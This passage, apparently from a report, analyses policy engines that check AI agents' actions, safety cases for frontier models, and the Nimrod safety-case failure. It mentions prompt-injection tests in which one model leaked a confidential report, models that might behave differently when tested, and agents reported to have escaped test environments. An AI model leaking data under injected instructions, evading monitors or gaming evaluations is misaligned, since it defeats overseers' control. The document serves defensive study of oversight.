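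The proof work uncovered four bugs in the validator, including one that could have made it run forever. Testing found another 21 bugs in various components, so a proof about the model wasn't enough by itself. Eight of those were in code for reading and formatting policies, which has no Lean model. Testing can miss a rare disagreement between the Rust version and the Lean model, so the evidence for the Rust version is weaker than a proof, but it is still much stronger than the evidence for most software that controls access.

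Torlak extended the Lean work to comparing policies. She proved that if the solver finds no difference between two policies, none exists, and that any difference it reports is real. Both results assume that the solver works correctly and, like every Lean proof, rely on Lean's kernel. The Rust version of the analysis is again tested against the Lean one.

### Two refunds on one order

Suppose a customer complains twice about order 1182, and the agent proposes a $400 refund each time. Cedar allows both because each is below $500, and the customer receives $800. Cedar has applied the rule correctly, but whoever coded "up to $500" set the limit per refund, when the company probably meant it to cover the whole order.

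The second reading needs a memory of past actions:

```
allow_refund(order, amount):
    if refunded[order] + amount > 500:  return DENY
    refunded[order] = refunded[order] + amount
    return ALLOW
```

The first refund brings the total refunded on the order to $400. The second would bring it to $800, so the program denies it. The program would still allow a later refund of $100.

An application that uses Cedar could keep this total and supply it in the context. The Cedar rule would then need only a sum and a comparison, but Cedar's proofs would not cover the code that keeps the total.

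That code has to deal with failures. The program above adds the $400 before the payment goes through. If the payment then fails, the customer has received nothing and the agent can't try again. Restoring the $400 after an apparent failure would let the agent retry, but the customer could be paid twice if the payment had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a policy language with this kind of memory. An Agenra permission has a quota, which each use reduces before the tool runs, and a failed attempt still counts. Quotas count uses and can't add up sums of money, so Agenra couldn't express the $500 total directly. The nearest rule, in simplified notation, would be:

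```
refund.issue("order-1182") { quota: 1, where: { amount: range(0, 500) } }
```

This stops the second $400 refund, but it would also stop a second refund of $20.

Agenra can also track where data came from. In its main example, an agent has to send Alice one public summary of a confidential report. The engine checks that the address came from the company's directory, that the text came from the program that removes confidential fields, and that the agent hasn't already tried to send the summary.

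Policies that depend on an agent's past actions are harder to change safely. Suppose an agent has two permissions, and the engine counts each action against the first one that fits and has quota left. Someone then widens the first permission.

| | Before: (1) delete B once, (2) delete A once | After: (1) delete A or B once, (2) delete A once |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both succeed | A uses permission 1, so B fails |
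| Delete A twice | The second attempt fails | Both succeed |

The change breaks a legitimate sequence of actions and allows one that the company didn't intend. Comparing single requests would not reveal either problem, because a fresh agent may still delete either file.

Agenra can certify that a policy change preserves every sequence of actions the old policy allowed. It searches for a way to match the old and new quotas so that whenever the old policy has enough left for an action, the new one does too, and the match still holds after the action. Lean checks the match. Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. It also certified a real change, in which an open-source app builder raised its free quota from five messages to ten.

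A certificate shows only that nothing legitimate has stopped working. For example, raising the limit on sending Alice's report from one to two qualifies for a certificate, but the certificate doesn't show whether it is safe to let the agent send the report twice.

Agenra's "verified core" is closer to the running system than Cedar's proofs are, because the Lean functions its proofs cover are the ones that check each call. Agenra's proofs don't cover the Python program that translates policies and calls the tools, or the descriptions of what each tool does. They also assume the engine handles one call at a time.

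### What a deployment has to supply

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) is unusually clear about which parts of its guarantee Lean has checked. Its example is an agent hired to test a client's websites for security flaws. The contract limits the agent to those sites, two types of web request and 10,000 requests in total, and allows it to send reports only to the client's dashboard.

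Before each action, a monitor checks that the target is in scope, that the type of action is allowed and not forbidden, that any declared disclosure goes to an approved destination, and that the budget covers the action. The condition for the budget is

cost of this action + total cost of past actions ≤ budget.

This is the rule the refund example needed, if cost is measured in dollars and each order has its own $500 budget.

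The main theorem is that the actions the monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is short. An empty history satisfies the contract, and the monitor adds an action only if the history will still satisfy it. The theorem requires no assumptions about the model, which could be mistaken or even malicious, but it depends on several facts about the deployment that Lean can't check.

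| Lean checks | The deployment has to ensure |
|---|---|
| The permitted actions always satisfy the contract | Every relevant action reaches the monitor before it happens |
| Actions that satisfy a stricter contract also satisfy the looser one | A denied action doesn't run |
| Software can always decide whether an action is permissible | The record of each action describes it correctly |
| Actions that satisfy two compatible contracts combined also satisfy each one | The contract says what the client meant |

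The last entry on the right is difficult even in this fairly technical example. "All subdomains of example.com" doesn't settle whether the agent may test a subdomain that another company hosts, so somebody has to decide that before the agent starts work.

David and colleagues also explain why approving tools in advance can't fully replace checking each action. A tool might run another program and attempt a forbidden action if that program ever finishes. To certify the tool as harmless, a reviewer would have to know that the program never finishes, and no general method can determine that for every program. Reviewers can still approve many simple tools in advance.

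All of these engines, including Cedar, are reliable only if every action passes through them and their inputs are true. AWS promises enforcement only for traffic that goes through the gateway. An auditor can look for ways around the gateway by comparing its list of tools with a separate inventory of the systems that the agent's accounts can use. The auditor should also check the gateway's settings, because customers can choose to log the engine's decisions without enforcing them, according to AWS's news blog. This mode is useful for trying out a new policy, but a denial logged in it doesn't block the action.

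The second assumption depends on where each input comes from. A user's identity comes from a login token that the model can't change. The model supplies the refund amount, but this is fairly safe because the payment tool pays the same amount that the engine checked. The order date is riskier because AWS's sample rule against refunds after 90 days also takes it from the model. If the model gets the date wrong, the engine will apply the rule to the wrong date. Taking the date from the order database would fix this.

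### Violations, usefulness and delay

Shivakumar and colleagues used the confidential report task to test how much the rules help, which a proof that the engine follows them doesn't show. They gave the task to two models, Qwen and Hermes, with no guard, with a guard they had written by hand, and with Agenra. In some runs, the material the agent read contained instructions to send the whole report.

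Without a guard, Qwen sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs and Hermes in 1 of 20. With either guard, neither model sent it. The guards did not change how often the models completed their real task. Both always completed it when there was no attack, but under attack Qwen completed it in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10. In a separate set of tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials show no security benefit from the guards.

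Agenra did no better than the handwritten guard at stopping leaks. Its advantage is that software can analyse its rules and certify changes to them. When the team replayed recorded calls, Agenra's policy allowed five that the handwritten guard refused, because the policy required the email to contain public text but not the report's summary in particular. The proofs about the policy were correct, but the policy itself lacked this requirement. The team added it, and the policy then blocked all five calls.

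The delay was negligible. Tasks of three to five calls took about 1 to 3 milliseconds with the Lean core, roughly twice as long as with a Python version. Other research systems take related approaches. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, AgentSpec checks rules while an agent runs, and Progent classifies changes to rules about tool inputs as narrowing or expanding them.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) adds a third possible decision, sending the action to a person for review. Its engine also requires particular kinds of evidence, such as an approved change ticket before an agent updates live software. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the engine made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. These results are less impressive than they sound because the benchmark's correct answers follow the same principles about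 evidence and review that the engine implements.

In a second, more informative test, two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian rules, and the team compared their answers with those of four systems.

| System | Agreed with the people | Wrongly allowed | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave Govern | 80% | 0 | Not reported for this test |
| Open Policy Agent | 80% | 0 | 1.89 milliseconds |
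| Cedar | 80% | 0 | 8.56 milliseconds |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | 97.3% | 0 | 1.34 seconds |

The three policy engines each made 30 errors, all by sending cases for review that the people would have allowed. The people would have allowed 80 cases, so each engine delayed more than a third of the harmless actions. The engines scored the same because they ran equivalent policies, so the result reflects how cautious the policies were and doesn't show which engine is best. The timings are only a rough guide because the systems ran in different ways.

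The language model's score may also overstate its reliability, because the test cases were probably quite clear. The two people agreed on all 150, whereas coders and annotators in earlier studies often disagreed about legal texts. Zero wrongly allowed actions in 150 cases is also compatible with a failure rate of 1 or 2%, which would matter to a company whose agents take thousands of actions a day.

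### A language model as the interpreter

Some rules can't be expressed as amounts and dates. A company might tell its agent to give refunds only for "reasonable complaints". Cedar can't read a customer's email and decide whether the complaint is reasonable, but a language model can.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, use language models to find the rules and apply them. One model reads a company's design documents and extracts rules about what an application may receive and produce. Software combines these rules with examples to make a prompt. After a security engineer approves the prompt, a second model checks each input and output against it. For example, in a human resources application, the second model should block a link to election news because the link has nothing to do with the job.

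The best model found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human resources application, and 19% for a security operations one. When enforcing the rules, GPT-4o correctly judged 68% to 73% of inputs and outputs, on sets of 100. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence, with people reviewing ambiguous cases. Newer models would very likely do better, as Gemma's result suggests.

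Even a more accurate model wouldn't provide the kind of guarantee that Cedar offers. If an engineer changes one word of the prompt, no solver can list the decisions that will change. Testing the model on thousands of examples can't establish that it will never approve a $5,000 refund. The text that the model judges, such as a persuasive email, may also influence its decision, but it can't change the result when Cedar compares $5,000 with a $500 limit.

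A company can combine coded rules with a model's judgement by letting the model veto an action but never authorise one. The rules would set the $500 limit, and the model would decide whether the complaint seemed reasonable. Cedar suits this arrangement because a prohibition always overrides a permission. Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to use the results of Amazon's filters for harmful content and sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). If the model wrongly objects, a customer with a good complaint has to wait for a person to review it. The company may pay for a bad complaint if the model fails to object, but no more than $500.

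## Safety cases for releasing frontier AI models

The $500 limit on refunds works because the company knows in advance which action to restrict. A developer that releases a frontier model can't list everything people will do with it, so it has to argue more generally that the risk is acceptable. Laws and company policies increasingly call for such arguments, and researchers have proposed ways for software to check parts of them.

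### What developers have to produce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The act defines catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

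The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit both SB 53 and the Code.

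OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the training team must answer a dissent, written by someone else, that identifies weaknesses in the argument. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to release.

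On the same day, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before release. AISI is not a regulator and tests models only with their developers' voluntary cooperation. Its researchers have written templates for safety cases, but no British law requires a developer to complete one.

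Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires an argument that software can check, so a developer can comply with a well-written PDF. OpenAI's guidelines call for structure, but a structured text isn't necessarily machine-readable. The committee's list of gaps covers whether evidence exists, not its format. Frontier AI therefore has nothing like FedRAMP's schemas. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes some of the missing tools. Developers would use a "builder" to assemble versioned cases, and a government body or accredited third party would use a "validator" to check that the cases are complete and consistent and that the evidence is authentic. A registry would store the approved versions.

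### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

One of AISI's templates shows what such a validator would have to work with. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out an argument that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. It has four stages:

1. List the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm (the risk models).
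2. For each one, choose tasks that can stand in for the real attack (the proxy tasks).
3. Decide how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets.
4. Run them and compare the results with the claim.

Suppose a developer worries that someone with little technical skill could use its model to break into a hospital's network. The developer builds a practice network with known weaknesses, gives the model the usual hacking tools, and lets it try to break in 40 times. The model fails every time, so the developer concludes that it can't help a novice break into a hospital's network.

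| Link in the argument | What software can check | What an expert must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers the serious risks | Every listed risk has a proxy task | Whether the list leaves one out |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the real attack | Every proxy task has a result | Whether the practice network is harder to enter than a hospital's |
| The test brought out the model's full ability | The tools, number of attempts and model hash match the plan | Whether a skilled user would get more out of the model |
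| The model failed | The logs show 40 attempts and no break-ins | Whether a partial success would already help an attacker |
| The risk is low enough | The calculated success rate is below the limit | Where the limit should be |

The items in the middle column are worth automating because a developer may well test one version of a model and release another, or drop a task that proved awkward to run, and a busy reviewer could miss either. But a developer could get every item right and still have a bad argument if the practice network is better defended than most hospital networks.

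Software can also do the statistics, which support a weaker claim than "never gets in." If the attempts are independent, 40 failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 7%, or around 70 break-ins per 1,000 attempts. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

Feakins and colleagues object to a more basic feature of the template. Its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. A program could find this gap by looking for claims joined directly to evidence. But the developer could pass this check by adding a box that reads "the tests show this", so a person would still have to read the box.

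It is now hard to make an inability argument about hacking for the strongest models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentions AI agents that have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The template remains useful for weaker models and for other abilities. The developer of a model that can hack has to argue instead that its safeguards and monitoring will prevent serious harm. That argument depends more on people and circumstances outside the model, which can change after release.

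### Noticing when the argument is out of date

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that helps a developer write a safety case and then monitors for changes that undermine it. The software uses two methods borrowed from work on self-driving cars. Consistency rules compare the argument with current information about the system. Safety performance indicators set a limit on a measurement tied to a particular claim, and crossing the limit casts doubt on that claim.

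For the hacking example, the developer might write one of each:

```
consistency rule:
  every tool in the released system is also in the test settings

indicator:
  claim:    "Public tools don't enable the model to break in"
  measure:  share of 40 attempts that succeed, repeated weekly
  limit:    0.05
```

In March the developer gives the released model a web browser, which it didn't have during the tests, so the consistency rule fails. The software marks the claim about the test settings as doubtful, then follows the links upwards and marks every claim that depends on it, including the one that justified the release. In June a hobbyist publishes a program that lets the model plan longer attacks, and the developer adds it to the weekly test. Four of the 40 attempts succeed, which raises the indicator to 10%, above its limit.

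The developer detected the first problem automatically because it owns both lists of tools. It detected the second only because an employee heard about the hobbyist's program and added it to the test. Otherwise, the indicator would have stayed at zero, just as it would if there were no problem. An entirely new kind of attack would have no indicator.

Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the model may change without notice, which undermines a safety case that assumed a fixed version. The company usually can't compute a hash of a model that runs on its supplier's computers, so it can only repeat its own tests regularly and hope they reveal any important change.

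Cârlan and colleagues describe the revision as semi-automated, meaning people still decide what to do about a flagged claim. They stress that for severe risks, the correctness of the original argument matters most. Their demonstration on AISI's template shows that the parts fit together, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a developer would get in a year or how many real changes the indicators would miss.

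A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Barrett and colleagues examined a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They identified three timing problems with the plan to take the agent offline if it misbehaves: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities during the period the safety case covers, and code already running in robots the company has sold. Shutting down the agent would not fix that code, so the safety case would have to link a warning to a review of past code, and possibly to a recall.

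OpenAI's guidelines contain similar rules for training. 卜 reports that if somebody finds a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan for pausing all affected runs. A training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The second rule is much easier to automate, since a program can measure how long an alert has gone unanswered but can't tell whether a security flaw invalidates an argument. The EU Code's list of conditions under which a justification would no longer hold could serve as a first draft of both kinds of rule.

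### Combining test results into one judgement

Most products contain several components, each with its own tests. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a way to combine the test results automatically. Each result goes into a record with six parts: an identifier for the property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence, and the conditions in which the result applies. When a team changes or combines components, the Composable Assurance Framework has rules for calculating new records from old ones. A release gate then compares the records with the company's policy.

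The evidence includes a hash of the model, as in the release rule at the start. In the printed example, only the model has a hash. The record identifies the test log by its storage location, so someone could edit the log and the model's hash would still match. Storing a hash of the log would fix this.

Zhao illustrates the rules with a chatbot that searches a collection of documents before it answers. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%. The team adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 80%. The framework calculates a new accuracy, weighted by the number of documents:

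(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

That figure is correct for the collection, but users may not ask about all the documents equally often. If half of their questions concern the new material, the relevant average is (0.95 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.88. A gate that requires 0.90 would let the update through on the first figure and block it on the second.

Another rule covers components that work in parallel. In the example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and the pair gets the lower score, 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but whether it is depends on what happens when the models disagree, which the example doesn't specify.

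Treat the scores as success rates on the same 100 inputs. The first model fails on 20 and the second on 40. If all 20 of the first model's failures are also failures of the second, both succeed on 60 inputs. If no failures overlap, there are 60 inputs on which one or the other fails, and both succeed on only 40. In general, for success rates a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both succeed) ≤ min(a, b).

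| What the system does when the models disagree | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the two answers at random | 0.7 on average |
| Always follows the weaker model | 0.6 |
| Counts as a failure | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |

The minimum is a cautious estimate in the first row and exact in the second. In the third row it is the best possible result, and the guaranteed rate is 0.4. The same applies to any system that works only when both of its parts do, such as a chatbot that has to find the right document and then read it correctly. The error grows with the number of parts. Ten necessary components that each score 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95, but a guaranteed success rate of 0.5. CLARISSA's method of adding up doubts gives the correct guaranteed rate, since doubts of 20% and 40% add up to 60%, which leaves 0.4.

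A third rule defines one property by means of others. In Zhao's example, the chatbot counts as "truthful" if its documents are accurate and its search function usually finds the right one. In the paper's formula, however, truthfulness implies the two conditions, while the gate uses the conditions to establish truthfulness. The Tokeneer case contained a similar reversal. The larger problem is that neither condition concerns the chatbot's answers, so a chatbot that found the right document but ignored it and made something up would still count as truthful.

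The last stage of the example deals with monitoring after release. The share of answers with factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, in a sample of 1,000. Under the policy, the software alerts an engineer when the rate is above 3% and restores the previous version when it is above 4%, so it does both. With a sample of this size, the true rate probably lies between 3.8% and 6.5%, so it is almost certainly above 3% but only probably above 4%. Zhao suggests the likely cause is that users had begun asking about topics the documents didn't cover well. Restoring the previous version is therefore an odd remedy, because a version with older documents would probably handle those topics no better.

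Zhao presents the chatbot as an illustration, and a company could replace any of these rules with a better one. The design also lets the gate require a signed expert review before release. The example shows fairly clearly that the difficult part is choosing the rules. Each calculation above is quick to run and easy to reproduce, but several measure something slightly different from what the company needs to know.

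### A single number for confidence

Some researchers propose calculating how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. Graydon, the critic of formal arguments, and his NASA colleague Michael Holloway examined 12 such methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Most used either Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities using a diagram of what depends on what, or a related theory that represents ignorance separately.

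Graydon and Holloway recalculated the inventors' own examples with some details changed and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results. They also found that the inventors had usually supported their methods with an example whose result looked reasonable, and had rarely run an experiment or compared the numbers with the history of real systems.

An average can hide a weak claim, just as it hid the low fairness score in the AI Act example. Suppose three claims, about documentation, staff training and software tests, score 0.99 each. A fourth, that the model won't help people make biological weapons, has such poor evidence that it scores 0.2. The average is about 0.79. If the developer adds six more claims about documentation at 0.99, the average rises to about 0.91, although the evidence about weapons hasn't changed.

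Adding up doubts avoids this mistake, because the 80% doubt about weapons counts in full however many other claims there are. But it doesn't make the numbers themselves more reliable. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by observing thousands of valves, whereas the probability that a new model has no hidden goals is somebody's opinion, and the software runs the same calculation whether that person enters 0.98 or 0.7. A developer can reasonably use such figures to find the weakest claim in a case. Until somebody has shown that cases with higher scores fail less often, a regulator shouldn't accept a total of 0.95 as a reason to approve a release.

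### What a signed test result proves

An outsider who reads "0 of 40 attempts succeeded" also has to trust that the developer ran the test and reported the result honestly. If the developer digitally signs the results file, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since then, but the signature doesn't show that the result was true in the first place.

Hardware attestation is stronger. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner normally can't read or alter. In outline, the process goes like this:

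1. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test, both encrypted.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that leads back to the manufacturer.
3. The program runs the test and releases the score, together with hashes of the model and the test.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

The auditor tests the model without getting a copy of it. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. Users can later verify that they are using the model the auditor tested. Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype and used it to run typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

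An attested result is good evidence that a particular program tested a particular model and produced a particular score. Attestation would not have exposed the flawed scoring program in the release rule at the start, because that program really did produce the score of 12%. It also does not reveal how many other runs there were, unless the auditor controls when the test runs or receives a record of every attempt. A model that recognises the test and behaves differently would still get a genuine certificate.

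The auditor must also trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys used for attestation. An attacker with those keys can forge certificates. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers don't have. But a developer that runs the test in its own data centre does have it, and the developer is the party the auditor wants to guard against. Running the test on a computer the developer doesn't own would reduce the risk.

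### What reviewers found

On 20 October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026.

METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In terms of Rushby's testing model, the evidence might have looked much the same whether the risk was low or high.

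Suppose Anthropic had written its argument as a logic program, with limited capability, safeguards and alignment as three separate reasons to believe that the risk is low. A checker would report that the conclusion follows, and METR would agree with the conclusion. But the program would not show that the conclusion depended mostly on limited capability, a reason that would no longer hold if the next release were a more powerful model. Once METR had pointed this out, Anthropic could attach an indicator to the capability claim, and software could monitor that indicator from then on.

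METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody could have reached that view from the public report alone, even with software to check it. Access to the company's private material may therefore help outside reviewers more than a better format for what it publishes. A program could still help a little by listing every claim whose evidence is confidential, so that readers know what they are taking on trust.

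Some developers are starting to give outsiders that kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace and rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to undergo before wider use by staff. Software can enforce this requirement by refusing access until a result exists, but assessors have to judge whether the evaluation was any good.

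Feakins and colleagues criticize the whole approach, however good a particular report may be. They come from engineering safety, and they think AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Most safety cases for frontier AI argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that firing birds at it is only one step in demonstrating its safety. An AI developer would similarly have to explain which data it left out of training, which methods it chose and why, and how it will handle problems until it retires the model.

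The example safety case from Feakins and colleagues covers two hazards: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Software could easily require this layout and report, say, that the deception branch has nothing under "development". This check would catch many of the safety cases that cover only release, which Feakins and colleagues criticize. But a developer could pass it by filling the gap with any document that mentions training.

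Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides what counts as a hazard. One influential paper on frontier safety cases sets the threshold at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, while SB 53 sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches such a figure. A threshold makes a safety case easier to program because harms below it are left out. As a result, a case can be complete by its own rules without covering a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

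It is fair to ask this side for more evidence too. Feakins and colleagues offer an illustration, but they don't test whether reviewers of an AI system find more problems when the safety case covers the system's whole life. Engineers also design an engine part by part, whereas Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. This difference supports the AI researchers' position, because a safety case has to rely more on testing when the design explains less. But that reliance also makes gaps in the tests more serious, so it is hardly a reason to leave out the rest of the case.

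### Whether anybody understands the case

A reviewer can question the people who wrote a safety case, but this works less well if a language model wrote most of it. Barrett and colleagues observe that a good case used to be evidence that its writers understood their system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. They argue that this link is weakening because companies are rushing to release models and AI can produce a coherent argument that nobody in the company has thought through. They warn of this danger but have not measured how often it happens.

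One proposal is to make the decision-maker's understanding something that an auditor can assess. The person who decides on a release writes a short assurance case whose top claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. The case covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision in that way. For each of these four, the person has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 combinations to test. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

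A companion document records the simplifications in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a statement that isn't strictly true but is true enough for the purpose. An example from the hacking case is "The 40 attempts are independent." This assumption does little harm if the attempts differ slightly from one another, but a lot if the model made the same typing mistake in all 40. No check on form or logic would identify it as a simplification, because it looks like any other premise.

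Members of the team tested the method on the RobotCorp scenario by playing people in the company and applying the method to its decision. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision itself. They consider these changes the main benefit. They also found that a company like RobotCorp would need a safety case from the underlying model's developer to build its own, and that frontier developers don't currently provide one.

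Structured data could make some of these tests easy to run. An auditor might tell an executive that the released model is about to get a web browser, and ask which claims in the safety case this puts in doubt. The software can already identify these claims by following the links between them. An executive who can name most of them and explain why they depend on the tools has shown decent evidence of understanding. If the executive names a claim that the software didn't flag, the case may be missing a link. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for all four subjects, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is not known how many executives would pass or whether those who did would make better decisions.

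## Two systems that passed their checks: Nimrod and Volkswagen

Safety cases for frontier models are too new to have a long record of outcomes, but older industries have such records. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight in 2006, a year after its safety case was finished. The safety case contained false statements that people at the aircraft's base could have corrected. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States that met the pollution limit in the laboratory but emitted many times that limit on the road. The laboratory results were accurate, so the problem was much harder to find than the errors in the Nimrod safety case.

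### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a fuselage compartment. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is quite possible that nothing broke, because the duct and the overflow valve both worked as designed. If so, a check for faulty parts would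 have found nothing wrong.

Military rules had required safety cases for aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third in 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the duct, was both.

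At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. In his 2017 lecture *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

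The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that it had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

Haddon-Cave puts much of this down to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork about something they already knew. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had heard of the safety case. Auditors were also unlikely to notice errors in it, since Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check how the document was produced rather than whether it was right. He thinks a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

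### Which faults software could have caught

The Military Aviation Authority goes through the safety case's errors one by one, so we can ask what a program would have needed to find each mistake.

| In the safety case | In reality | What a program would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of hazards open, 30% unclassified | Nobody had resolved them | The list of hazards |
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | An accurate equipment list for each compartment |
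| The duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight | Operating procedures or flight data |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, about one leak a fortnight | Maintenance records and flying hours |
| Insulation kept the ducts cool | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition | A recent inspection |
| Nothing about fuel running back from the overflow valve | Earlier experience had shown that this could happen | Somebody to add the hazard |
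| H73 was "Tolerable" | It could destroy the aircraft | A correct assessment by an expert |

A completeness rule like the one in the drone case would have caught the first fault immediately. In simplified form, the rule would have given these results for H73 before and after the ministry's team dealt with it:

```
H73   status: open     category: unclassified   ->  FAIL
H73   status: closed   category: tolerable      ->  PASS
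```

The first result would have been valuable, because BAE Systems could not have kept quiet about the open hazards at the handover if a program had printed the total. But the aircraft was just as likely to catch fire after the second result as before it. A rule of this kind might even do some harm, because the quickest way for a team under pressure to clear its list is to choose a mild category for everything left on it.

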